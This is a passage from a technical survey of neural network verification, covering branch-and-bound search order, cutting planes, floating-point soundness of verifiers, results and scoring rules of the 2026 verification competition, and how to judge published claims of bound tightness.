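In their small example, the first two cases have bounds of 2.52 and 2.65. Opening the case with 2.65 first leads to a violating input with two fewer bound computations than treating both cases in turn. Their tool, ABONN, adds a bonus for branches it has rarely explored, in case the score is misleading. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of score in a tool called Oliva. One version of Oliva always opens the most promising case, while another sometimes opens less promising ones, but less often as the run goes on.

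| Tool | Problems | Largest speedup, MNIST | Largest speedup, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN | 552 | 15.2 | 24.7 |
| Oliva | 690 | 25 | 80 |

These are the best results on any single problem, not averages. Zhang and colleagues say that Oliva is particularly efficient when the property is false. This is expected because one violating input ends the search, whereas a proof has to close every case, regardless of order.

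Ren and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Oliva, later compared it with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems. Oliva found 44 violations and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva proved 284 properties, 80 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

The order in which the search splits cases affects the bound a stopped run gives, even when the property is true. Suppose four open cases have bounds 5, 1, 1 and 1. Only splitting the case with bound 5 can lower U. Splitting the others first may close more of the region in the same time, but it leaves U at 5. A search that follows one path to its end before returning to the rest can leave U at its starting value for most of the run. Setting λ = 0 in the score above always selects the case with the largest bound, so a rule designed to find violations also suits a user who wants a low U.

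### Cutting planes inferred from closed cases

Information from a closed case can also tighten the bounds elsewhere in the same search. Suppose the search closes the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any violating input must then activate at least one of them. Let p be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Then every violating input satisfies

p₁ + p₃ ≥ 1.

Zhou and colleagues add such inequalities to the linear relaxation of the other cases, where each p may take any value between 0 and 1. If another part of the search makes neuron 3 inactive, the inequality forces p₁ = 1, so neuron 1 must be active and needs no split. For a closed case, the general inequality is that the sum of p over its active neurons, minus the sum over its inactive ones, is at most a − 1, where a is the number of active neurons.

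An inequality that involves many neurons excludes very little, so the BICCOS method tries to shorten it. If making neuron 3 inactive is enough to close the case, whatever neuron 1 does, the inequality becomes p₃ ≥ 1. BICCOS scores the neurons by their influence on the bound to decide which ones to drop. It also runs several shallow searches before the main one to collect inequalities early.

An earlier method got its cutting planes from a general-purpose solver, which may find none before the time limit on a large network. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cutting planes and proves more properties than the other leading verifiers, including on large CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers that the earlier method couldn't handle.

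An ordinary cutting plane holds for every real run of the network, but an inferred one excludes real inputs that the search has already proved safe, so a bound computed with it covers only the remaining inputs. If this bound is positive when the run stops, it is still a valid U for the whole region, because f is at most 0 on the excluded inputs. If it is negative, the property is proved, but U must be the largest of this bound and the bounds of the closed cases. For example, if a closed case has a bound of −0.5 and the remaining inputs have a bound of −1, the run has proved U = −0.5.

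### Random formulas in the 2026 competition

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests verifiers on networks built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Each network has one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. One output reaches 1 when the assignment satisfies the formula, and the other is positive unless every input is 0 or 1. The correct answers are known in advance, and the time limits for all 100 problems add up to 2.8 hours.

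Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Unsatisfiable, proved (of 50) | Satisfiable, solution found (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 each | 50 each | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 each | 50 each | 0 |
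| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Ten of the thirteen tools found a satisfying assignment for at least 49 of the satisfiable formulas, but only five proved all the unsatisfiable ones.

All four tools with perfect scores split the problem into cases. NeuralSAT also learns clauses from closed cases, as SAT solvers do. SuperSimple computes linear bounds without splitting, but penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples make its 31 proofs hard to interpret. Agate's developer attributes its poor results partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

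The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about how running time grows in the worst case, so the perfect scores don't conflict with it. The tools can't have checked every assignment one by one, because a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ of them, but modern SAT solvers also settle random formulas of this size within seconds. Showing how the running time grows would require larger formulas chosen to be hard for SAT solvers.

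## Checking that the bound is sound

The proof that f* ≤ U assumes exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs. In practice, computers round numbers when they run the verifier or the network, and verifiers have bugs. Any of these can leave a user with a certificate for a property that the network in use violates.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Verifiers compute in floating point, which stores about seven significant digits in 32-bit format and sixteen in 64-bit. The computer normally rounds each result to the nearest number it can store. Suppose it kept only three significant digits, and a neuron added two inputs that are at most 1.00 and 0.004. The true upper bound on the sum is 1.004, but the computer would round it to 1.00, and the verifier would give a false bound.

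Outward rounding keeps the bounds valid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. In the example, it gives 1.01, which is valid but slightly loose. These small excesses add up over many operations and make the final bound looser. Outward rounding also takes extra programming, because standard matrix-multiplication routines round to nearest.

Developers seldom state whether their tools do this. Of the thirteen tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce for the 2026 competition, only PyRAT's includes a claim of floating-point soundness, and only for runs on a CPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an earlier description without that restriction, from a year when PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 its machine had a GPU, so the claim may not cover all of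 its results. The α,β-CROWN team states that its tool computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point but not how it rounds, so the tool may still round outward. A user who needs to know has to ask the developers or read the code.

Verifiers that call a general-purpose optimiser have a further problem, which is that these solvers accept solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount. Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to provoke numerical errors in verification. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, certified images they should have rejected, while DeepPoly, DeepZ, GCP-CROWN and the 64-bit version of β-CROWN did not.

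An attack can expose an unsound bound. Since A ≤ f* ≤ U, a single input in X with f(x) > U proves that the verifier made a mistake. The same test works inside the network, by running some inputs from X and checking that every neuron stays within its computed interval. The verifier ACT includes such a check, according to Ladner and colleagues. Passing it doesn't prove soundness, since the sampled inputs may miss the error. A proof that only just succeeds is also worth repeating in 64-bit arithmetic. If U moves from −0.00001 to 0.00002, the first proof succeeded only because of rounding error.

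### The network that actually runs

Even perfect outward rounding guarantees the bound only for the network as a mathematical function. The deployed network also rounds, and its output depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

Szász and colleagues give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right gives 0. The next number after 2⁵³ that the format can store is 2⁵³ + 2, so the computer rounds the first sum back to 2⁵³. Changing the order to 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

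Suppose a verifier computes an interval for this sum with outward rounding. In the second order it gets [1, 1], which is exact for the mathematical function but excludes the 0 that a deployed network may produce. In the first order it gets [0, 2], which contains both results. Higher precision would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 1.

Szász and colleagues prove in general that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the deployed output if it follows the deployed network's number format and order of additions. If the order can vary, a verifier's interval misses a possible output for some sums. To avoid this, a verifier could look for the order that gives the most extreme result, but they show that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it, and they suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

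In practice, the order of additions varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. To demonstrate this, the researchers altered an MNIST classifier so that its answers depended on the precision or the order of additions. One altered network, running in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

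They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images, because each altered network could behave incorrectly in some setting.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

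Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the "harder" column to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough. None of the eight software and hardware settings they tried triggered the hardest network, though some order of additions would. All these networks were built to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary classifier has a false certificate. The results matter most to people who receive a network from a supplier they don't trust.

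### When a margin protects the claim

A certificate for the mathematical network can still cover the deployed one if it has enough slack. Suppose we can prove that rounding changes the violation score by at most e at every input in X. The deployed score is then at most U + e, so the property holds in deployment if

U ≤ −e.

With e = 0.003, U = −0.1 is enough but U = −0.001 is not. A verifier normally stops as soon as U ≤ 0, so its proof may have almost no slack even if f* is far below zero. The user can require this slack by adding e to the violation score before running the verifier. Branch and bound then closes a case only if the original score is at most −e there. A tight bound leaves more of the true margin available to absorb rounding.

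We can't judge whether a margin is large enough without knowing e. For example, the constant violation score ½ − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³) is exactly −½, which seems a comfortable margin, but a computer that evaluates the bracket from left to right computes the score as +½.

In any order of addition, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format and 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. A safe e can therefore be chosen without knowing the order. For the three numbers in the bracket, the formula gives about 4, so the margin of ½ isn't enough. For 100 numbers between −1 and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives about 0.0006. But the formula allows for the worst case at every step, and later layers can amplify the errors of earlier ones, so e for a whole network may be much larger than the errors that actually occur.

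In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much rounding error matters for certificates based on Lipschitz constants. Such a certificate requires the winning class to lead every other class by more than L times the radius, where L is an upper bound on the lead's Lipschitz constant. L is usually too high, which leaves some slack, but the slack may not absorb the rounding error at small radii, because the required lead shrinks to zero with the radius and the rounding error doesn't.

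Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that computes in exact fractions. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009.

These radii are far below the standard ones, which range from 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard radii, his search found no false certificate for any of the three networks. The networks' rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed by a wide margin. He then changed the networks' weights so that the rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The MNIST classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the radius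 that the network classified differently. It found 204 such cases for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. The search can miss cases, so these are minimum counts.

### Certifying the floating-point network

Murray accounts for rounding error by requiring the winning class to lead by more than L times the radius, plus a proved bound on how far rounding can move the scores at any input within the radius. The method must also show that no number grows too large for the format, because the standard error formulas fail in that case.

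The new check takes milliseconds per image on a CPU and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It certifies fewer images than the old check, but the loss was small on every network except the CIFAR-10 one. Measuring that network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. A competing tool, ERAN's GPUPoly, also accounts for floating-point rounding but certified almost no images on four of five image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray attributes most of GPUPoly's losses to how it accounts for its own rounding.

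The method covers only fully connected networks and excludes activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, whose computation itself involves rounding. The image classifiers in the tests were specially trained for Lipschitz certificates. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program that has no such proof.

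A more direct approach is to verify the code that runs. Software verifiers for C programs can follow each floating-point operation exactly, so they can detect errors that do not appear in the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). Mathematically, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

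Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so for now this approach is an option only for very small pieces of a network.

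Users who control the deployment can also make soundness easier to achieve. If the hardware, library, number format and order of additions never change, bound propagation that imitates them exactly is sound for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound. In either case, the certificate holds only for that setting, and a software update may require a new certificate.

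### Bugs and hidden counterexamples

A verifier can also give a wrong answer because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice on most benchmarks because nobody knows the correct answers to the difficult problems. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, the mistake goes undetected unless an attack finds the violating input.

SoundnessBench addresses this by planting violating inputs that standard attacks rarely find. The 2026 version, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, has two networks and 60 properties. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that runs an ordinary gradient attack before computing bounds, found none of the violations. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, so most of these properties are false. A verifier that reports a false property as proved is unsound. Avoiding this error on the benchmark doesn't establish soundness, because the verifier may still be unsound on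 other networks or may just answer "unknown" often.

Other benchmarks can miss unsound tools. One tests image classifiers called vision transformers, and its designers warn that it may not reveal such tools because they removed most images where an attack succeeded. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties in this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but no tool found a violation, so a program that always printed "holds" would have received the same full score.

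A low error count doesn't show that a tool proves anything. SobolBox, for example, searches for the network's largest and smallest outputs and answers "holds" if the values it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound because the search can miss the true extremes. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

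To count errors, the organisers first had to decide what makes a counterexample valid. Earlier contests let counterexamples miss the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both count as correct. For example, the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 2 on its box, but the input (1.00001, 0), just outside the box, gives 2.00002. With a tolerance on the input, this would count as a violation of a true property.

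In 2026, a counterexample had to lie inside the input region, with no tolerance. The organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violated the property, the counterexample counted as correct and any claimed proof was rejected. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but other tools' proofs were still accepted.

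In that last case, one tool can still earn full points for proving a property while another earns them for refuting it. The reference run also rounds, so if a property holds by a tiny margin, the run could produce a slightly positive violation score that overrides a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome of borderline cases may change with the numerical details, and call the rule a compromise.

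Their table of "incorrect results (or missing CE [counterexample])" covers the main track's 3,373 problems. It doesn't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, but the scores on individual benchmarks narrow down what went wrong in some cases.

| Tool | Count | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with no valid counterexample on any |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
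| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on networks built from logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on false properties, and at least 2 of the other 3 on true ones |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on false properties |
| CORA | 1 | on a satisfiable formula |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | on SoundnessBench |

If a verifier makes an error on a property that holds, it must have wrongly reported a violation, which is a nuisance but doesn't certify anything false. If the property is false, the verifier may have wrongly certified it, or correctly reported a violation but given an unusable counterexample.

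For the sentence classifiers, two tools settled all 1,080 problems and found 418 true properties and 662 false ones. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the true ones, so at most 28 of its 86 errors were on true properties and at least 58 were on false ones. By the same reasoning, at least 7 of its 8 errors on SoundnessBench were on false properties. Both deductions assume that no counterexample earned its points only through the tolerance. NeuralSAT may therefore have produced anywhere from no false proofs to dozens. For nnenum's 54 errors, we can't even tell from the totals which properties were true.

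Agate's total is probably weak evidence about false proofs, because its developer reported a counterexample bug that would explain why it has no valid counterexamples on any benchmark. The organisers have published each tool's result files, so anyone who depends on one of these tools can look up its answer to each problem.

Five tools had no errors. One of them, Vibecheck, finished second overall. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

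### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of trusting a large verifier, a user can ask it to write down its proof and have a small, separate program check it. For the two-neuron network, the three cases from branch and bound give a proof that the output never exceeds 2:

| Case | The output is at most | Constraints to add up |
|---|---|---|
| x₁+x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁−x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ times x₁ ≤ 1, ½ times −x₂ ≤ 1 |
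| x₁+x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁−x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 times x₁ ≤ 1 |
| x₁+x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁−x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁+x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box, that the middle column follows from the network and its relaxation, and that the constraints add up to a limit of 2. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers. Every floating-point weight is exactly a fraction, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in the verifier's multipliers slightly loosen the bound that the checker computes, but the proof still succeeds if there is enough slack.

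Checking a proof catches both rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, as long as the checker is correct. But the proof can be very long. If a search closed a million cases, the proof has to record all of them, and unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no short proof in any format. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so in 2026 a tool could still earn points for a proof that nobody had checked.

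A checked proof of this kind covers the network only in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed network, the checker has to confirm U ≤ −e instead of U ≤ 0, where e is a bound on the rounding error. This bound must be proved separately.

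## Measuring the gap and reading a claim of tightness

No fast verifier can guarantee a small gap on every network, so users have to measure the gap themselves. Knowing how to measure it also helps them judge published claims, because a "tight" bound may be close to the exact value, close to the value an attack found, or only closer to the exact value than an older method's bound.

### Measuring the gap on one network

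Choose an input region X and a violation score f, then:

1. Run the verifier and record the certified upper bound U.
2. Run a strong attack and record A, the largest value of f it finds in X.
3. Report U − A as an upper limit on the gap.
4. On instances small enough for a complete verifier, compute the true maximum f* and see how much of U − A comes from the verifier and how much from the attack.

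The true maximum f* lies between the attack's value A and the verifier's bound U, so the bound's gap, U − f*, and the attack's shortfall, f* − A, are both at most U − A. If U − A is small, both the bound and the attack's value are close to f*.

The measured gap U − A depends on how thorough the attack is. For example, the two-neuron network f = ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, has a true maximum of 2, but linear bounds give U = 3. On a quarter of the box, both neurons output 0 and the gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts there never moves, so it reports A = 0 and U − A = 3. From almost any other starting point, it reaches A = 2, so U − A = 1. With ten random starts, the chance that all ten begin in the flat quarter is about one in a million.

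The verifier's linear bound can also provide a starting point for an attack. Here the bound is x₁ + 2, which is largest where x₁ = 1, and f equals 2 at every such input. Attacks on real networks need far more effort. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark whose designers searched each image with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each.

Whether U − A is large depends on the range of the output. A second attack can search for the smallest output. If the smallest it finds is a, the true range is at least A − a, so the range-relative error is at most (U − A)/(A − a). If the attacks on the two-neuron network reach only 1.9 and 0.1, this limit is 1.1/1.8, or about 0.61, while the true error is 0.5.

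For distances, the gap is measured as a ratio. If a verifier certifies radius r and an attack finds a violating input at distance R, the minimum adversarial distortion r₀ lies between r and R, so r₀/r is at most R/r.

### When U − A is wide

A large U − A doesn't show whether the verifier's bound is loose or the attack is weak. The two networks below have the same U − A for opposite reasons. The verifier uses linear bounds on both networks, and the attack tries a hundred random inputs on each.

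| Network | A | f* | U | U − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2000x) − ReLU(2000x), x from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1000·ReLU(1000x − 999) − 1, x from 0 to 1 | −1 | 999 | 999 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the attack is exact and the bound is 1,000 too high. In the bottom row, the bound is exact, but the attack missed the narrow interval where the function is positive. Without knowing f*, a user can't tell these cases apart. For the same reason, a larger U − A on one network than on another doesn't mean the verifier did worse there.

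An exact solution, when one is available, shows how large the gap is. For MNIST, the exact solver Reluplex could handle only networks with fewer than 100 neurons. Weng and colleagues ran both an attack and their verifier, Fast-Lin, on two of these networks. The table gives the average radii in box distance.

| Network | Certified | Exact | Attack | Exact ÷ certified | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
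| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The verifier's looseness accounts for about 94% of the gap between the certified and attack radii on the two-layer network, and 78% on the three-layer network. The attack also got worse with the extra layer, with its radius going from 4% too large to 19% too large.

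No exact radius was available for the larger networks. For MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the ratio of attack radius to certified radius was 4.2 with two layers, 6.7 with three and 16 with four. For CIFAR-10 networks with five to seven layers, the ratio was between 14 and 21. Results on the small networks suggest that most of this gap comes from the verifier, but this isn't proven, since the attack may also overestimate the exact radius by more on larger networks.

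### What was the bound compared with?

The same certified radius can support very different claims. Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0222 for the three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

| Compared with | Its radius | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| an older bound that multiplies the norms of the layers | 0.00007 | about 300 times better |
| a linear program | 0.0243 | within 9% |
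| an attack | 0.148 | at most 6.7 times too small on average |
| the exact radius | unknown | none |

All three claims are true, but only the comparison with the attack limits how far the certified radius can be from the true one. A 300-fold improvement over an older method may only mean that the older method was very loose.

The abstract by Weng and colleagues reports that the certified radii on small networks are two to three times smaller than the exact values. On larger networks, it compares them with the radii from linear programming instead and finds them "within 35% and usually around 10%". Because the baselines differ, these figures don't show that the bounds improve as networks grow.

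On the small networks, comparing Fast-Lin with linear programming reveals little of Fast-Lin's true error. On the two-layer network, Fast-Lin's radius was 3% below that of the best linear program and 60% below the exact radius. On the three-layer network, it was 7% below the linear program's and 66% below the exact radius. Both methods relax each neuron separately, so they share most of their error. The comparison does show whether the linear program is worth its extra computing time. On the larger networks, the linear program took 34 to 1,523 times as long as Fast-Lin and gave a similar radius, and above about 4,000 neurons it was infeasible.

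Readers should also check which radius a paper reports. Weng and colleagues picked a random rival class for each image and certified that the network would not switch to that class. In a separate test on the network in the table above, the average certified radius was 0.0183 against the runner-up class, 0.0221 against a random class and 0.0243 against the least likely one. To certify that the prediction doesn't change at all, a user needs the smallest radius over all rival classes, which is at most the radius for the runner-up.

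### A small measured ratio alongside a hardness theorem

The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln n. This result may seem to conflict with measured ratios of two to three.

It doesn't, because the theorem is about a promise for every network, while the measurements are averages for two trained ones. (The distances differ too: the theorem uses ℓ₁ distance and the measurements use box distance.)

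So a user can't apply the factor of three to a new network. To show that a violating input lies within three times the certified radius, the user has to find one.

### Certified accuracy is one end of a range

Papers on image classifiers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, which also counts correctly classified images that are robust but not proved so. As the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, a network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, so low certified accuracy doesn't show that a network is fragile.

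With a complete verifier, robust accuracy is at most the share of images certified plus the share that timed out. For his 2026 competition benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each of six networks with certified training. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
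|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

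The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so we can't tell from these results which network in each pair is more robust. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CNN-7 has 576 more certified images than the wide network, but the wide network has 775 more timeouts. If the same share of timeouts is robust for both networks, the wide network is ahead when that share exceeds 74%. At radius 8/255, the wide network would need at least 90 more robust images among its 132 timeouts than CNN-7 has among its 134, which is possible only if the shares of timeouts that are robust differ greatly between the two networks.

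How a paper counts timeouts can change the comparison completely. For the pair at radius 2/255:

| Treatment of timeouts | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| counted as not certified | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| left out of the total | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| counted as robust | 72.6% | 74.6% |

Only the top row gives certified accuracy. Excluding timeouts reduces a difference of almost six points to nearly zero, and counting them as robust reverses the ranking. Readers should therefore check that a paper reports timeouts separately and divides by the total number of test images.

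Leaving out queries that timed out does little harm if a paper discloses the omission and gives the timeout rate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which verifies small parts extracted from networks, allows α,β-CROWN 45 seconds per query and reports robustness only for the queries it settled. In the main results, the timeout rate was 1% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing network. If 80% of the settled queries were robust and 5% of all queries timed out, between 76% and 81% of all queries would be robust.

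An incomplete verifier can fail to prove an image robust without running out of time, so adding the timeouts no longer gives an upper limit. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how a loose relaxation leads a verifier to label a robust input "non-robust". In a table of results, that label may mean only "not proved". The upper limit then has to come from an attack. It is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose label the attack fails to change. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports this share next to certified accuracy, using projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes steps meant to increase the classifier's loss and moves back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

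### What a competition score measures

The annual competition gives points for verdicts, not for small gaps. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. These numbers don't show how tight its bounds were, even on the properties it proved, because a proof needs only U ≤ 0.

Many of the solved problems were cases where an attack succeeded. On a set of digit, house-number and photograph classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 127 violations and proved 25 properties. SuperSimple, the baseline that doesn't split, found 126 and proved 21. The scores of 100 and 96.7 mostly reflect how well the tools attack. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, or 27% as many. (Part of that difference may come from benchmarks that SuperSimple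 couldn't run, since the organisers list it as taking part in 17 and α,β-CROWN in 24.)

On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share, so a tool can score 100 without solving every problem. α,β-CROWN did this on the classifiers with certified training, where it solved 38 of 60 problems. Every benchmark counts equally, so a problem carries more weight when its benchmark has fewer problems. Each of the 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers is worth 8.3 points to the winning tool, while each of the 1,080 sentence-classifier problems is worth 0.09.

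The people who propose a benchmark choose its problems and time limits. The limit is 20 seconds per problem for the sentence classifiers. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it is 116 seconds, so that all 186 problems fit into six hours, although some originally took days to solve. A correct answer earns the same score whether it takes one second or almost the full time limit.

Benchmark proposers also remove problems that would not distinguish between the tools. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that CROWN could verify without splitting. SuperSimple, which computes its bounds with CROWN and a version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, proved none of the remaining properties. Because the easy images had been removed, this result doesn't show that linear bounds fail on most CIFAR-100 images.

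The benchmark with certified training deliberately includes hard problems. Kaulen sorted the images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken and drew ten for each network, three of them from the timeouts. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but 5% of the 60,000 original problems. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the benchmark and 95% of the original problems. The benchmark also allowed an average of six minutes per problem, compared with almost 17 in the original runs.

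Rankings can depend on settings and scoring rules too. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for other purposes, so a user's results may differ from those in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the 2025 competition under a second scheme, and the tools NNV and nnenum swapped places.

### How the choice of tests affects the result

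A small radius can make any verifier look tight. Suppose the box for the two-neuron network is centred at (0.5, 0). With radius 0.25 or less, both neurons are always active and linear bounds are exact, so a paper that tested only radius 0.25 could truthfully report a gap of zero. The gap grows to 0.25 at radius 0.5 and 0.75 at radius 1.

Small regions may suit an application, but readers need to know their size. One competition benchmark uses images from a camera that shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such a small movement does not cover a camera that shifts by a centimetre.

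How a network is trained can affect its certified radius as much as the choice of verifier does. On a three-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.022 after ordinary training and 0.173 after adversarial training. They used the same method both times, so the nearly eightfold increase came from the network. Comparing verifiers therefore requires running them on the same networks and images.

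Even then, how a network was trained can favour one verifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* notes that certified training can reduce the number of unstable neurons, which helps branch and bound. The paper reports a higher average certified accuracy for its own verifier than for α,β-CROWN on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, its verifier took about 305 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took about 120. The reported averages don't show how α,β-CROWN would have done with 305 seconds per image.

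The CIFAR-10 comparison used 200 images, so a single image changes the result by half a percentage point. A share measured on 200 random images can differ from the share among all similar images by about seven percentage points in either direction. Chance in training adds more variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained ten networks on each of two datasets, changing only the random seed and stopping each one when it reached a set test accuracy, and found that their certified robustness varied greatly. A result for one trained network may therefore be weak evidence about its architecture or training method.

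Averages can hide a very loose bound. Suppose two images have exact radii of 0.1 and 0.01, and a verifier certifies 0.05 and 0.0001. The average exact radius is 2.2 times the average certified radius, but the ratio for the second image is 100. Weng and colleagues also report ratios of averages, so the ratios for some of their images may have been much larger. A paper can avoid this problem by reporting the largest ratio for any image and the spread of the ratios.

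Comparing with exact values can bias the measured gap if the exact solver runs out of time on some problems and a paper drops them. The remaining problems are easier, and the fast bound is probably tighter on them. The paper should report how many problems it dropped, and it can still report U − A for them.

### A checklist for a published claim

The answers on the right are for the certified accuracy of 66.04% in the 2026 benchmark.

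| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Which quantity does the claim give: an output bound, a radius, or a share of images? | the share of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly and proved robust at radius 2/255 |
| What is it compared with: an exact value, an attack, another relaxation or an earlier tool? | the certified share plus timeouts, 72.62% |
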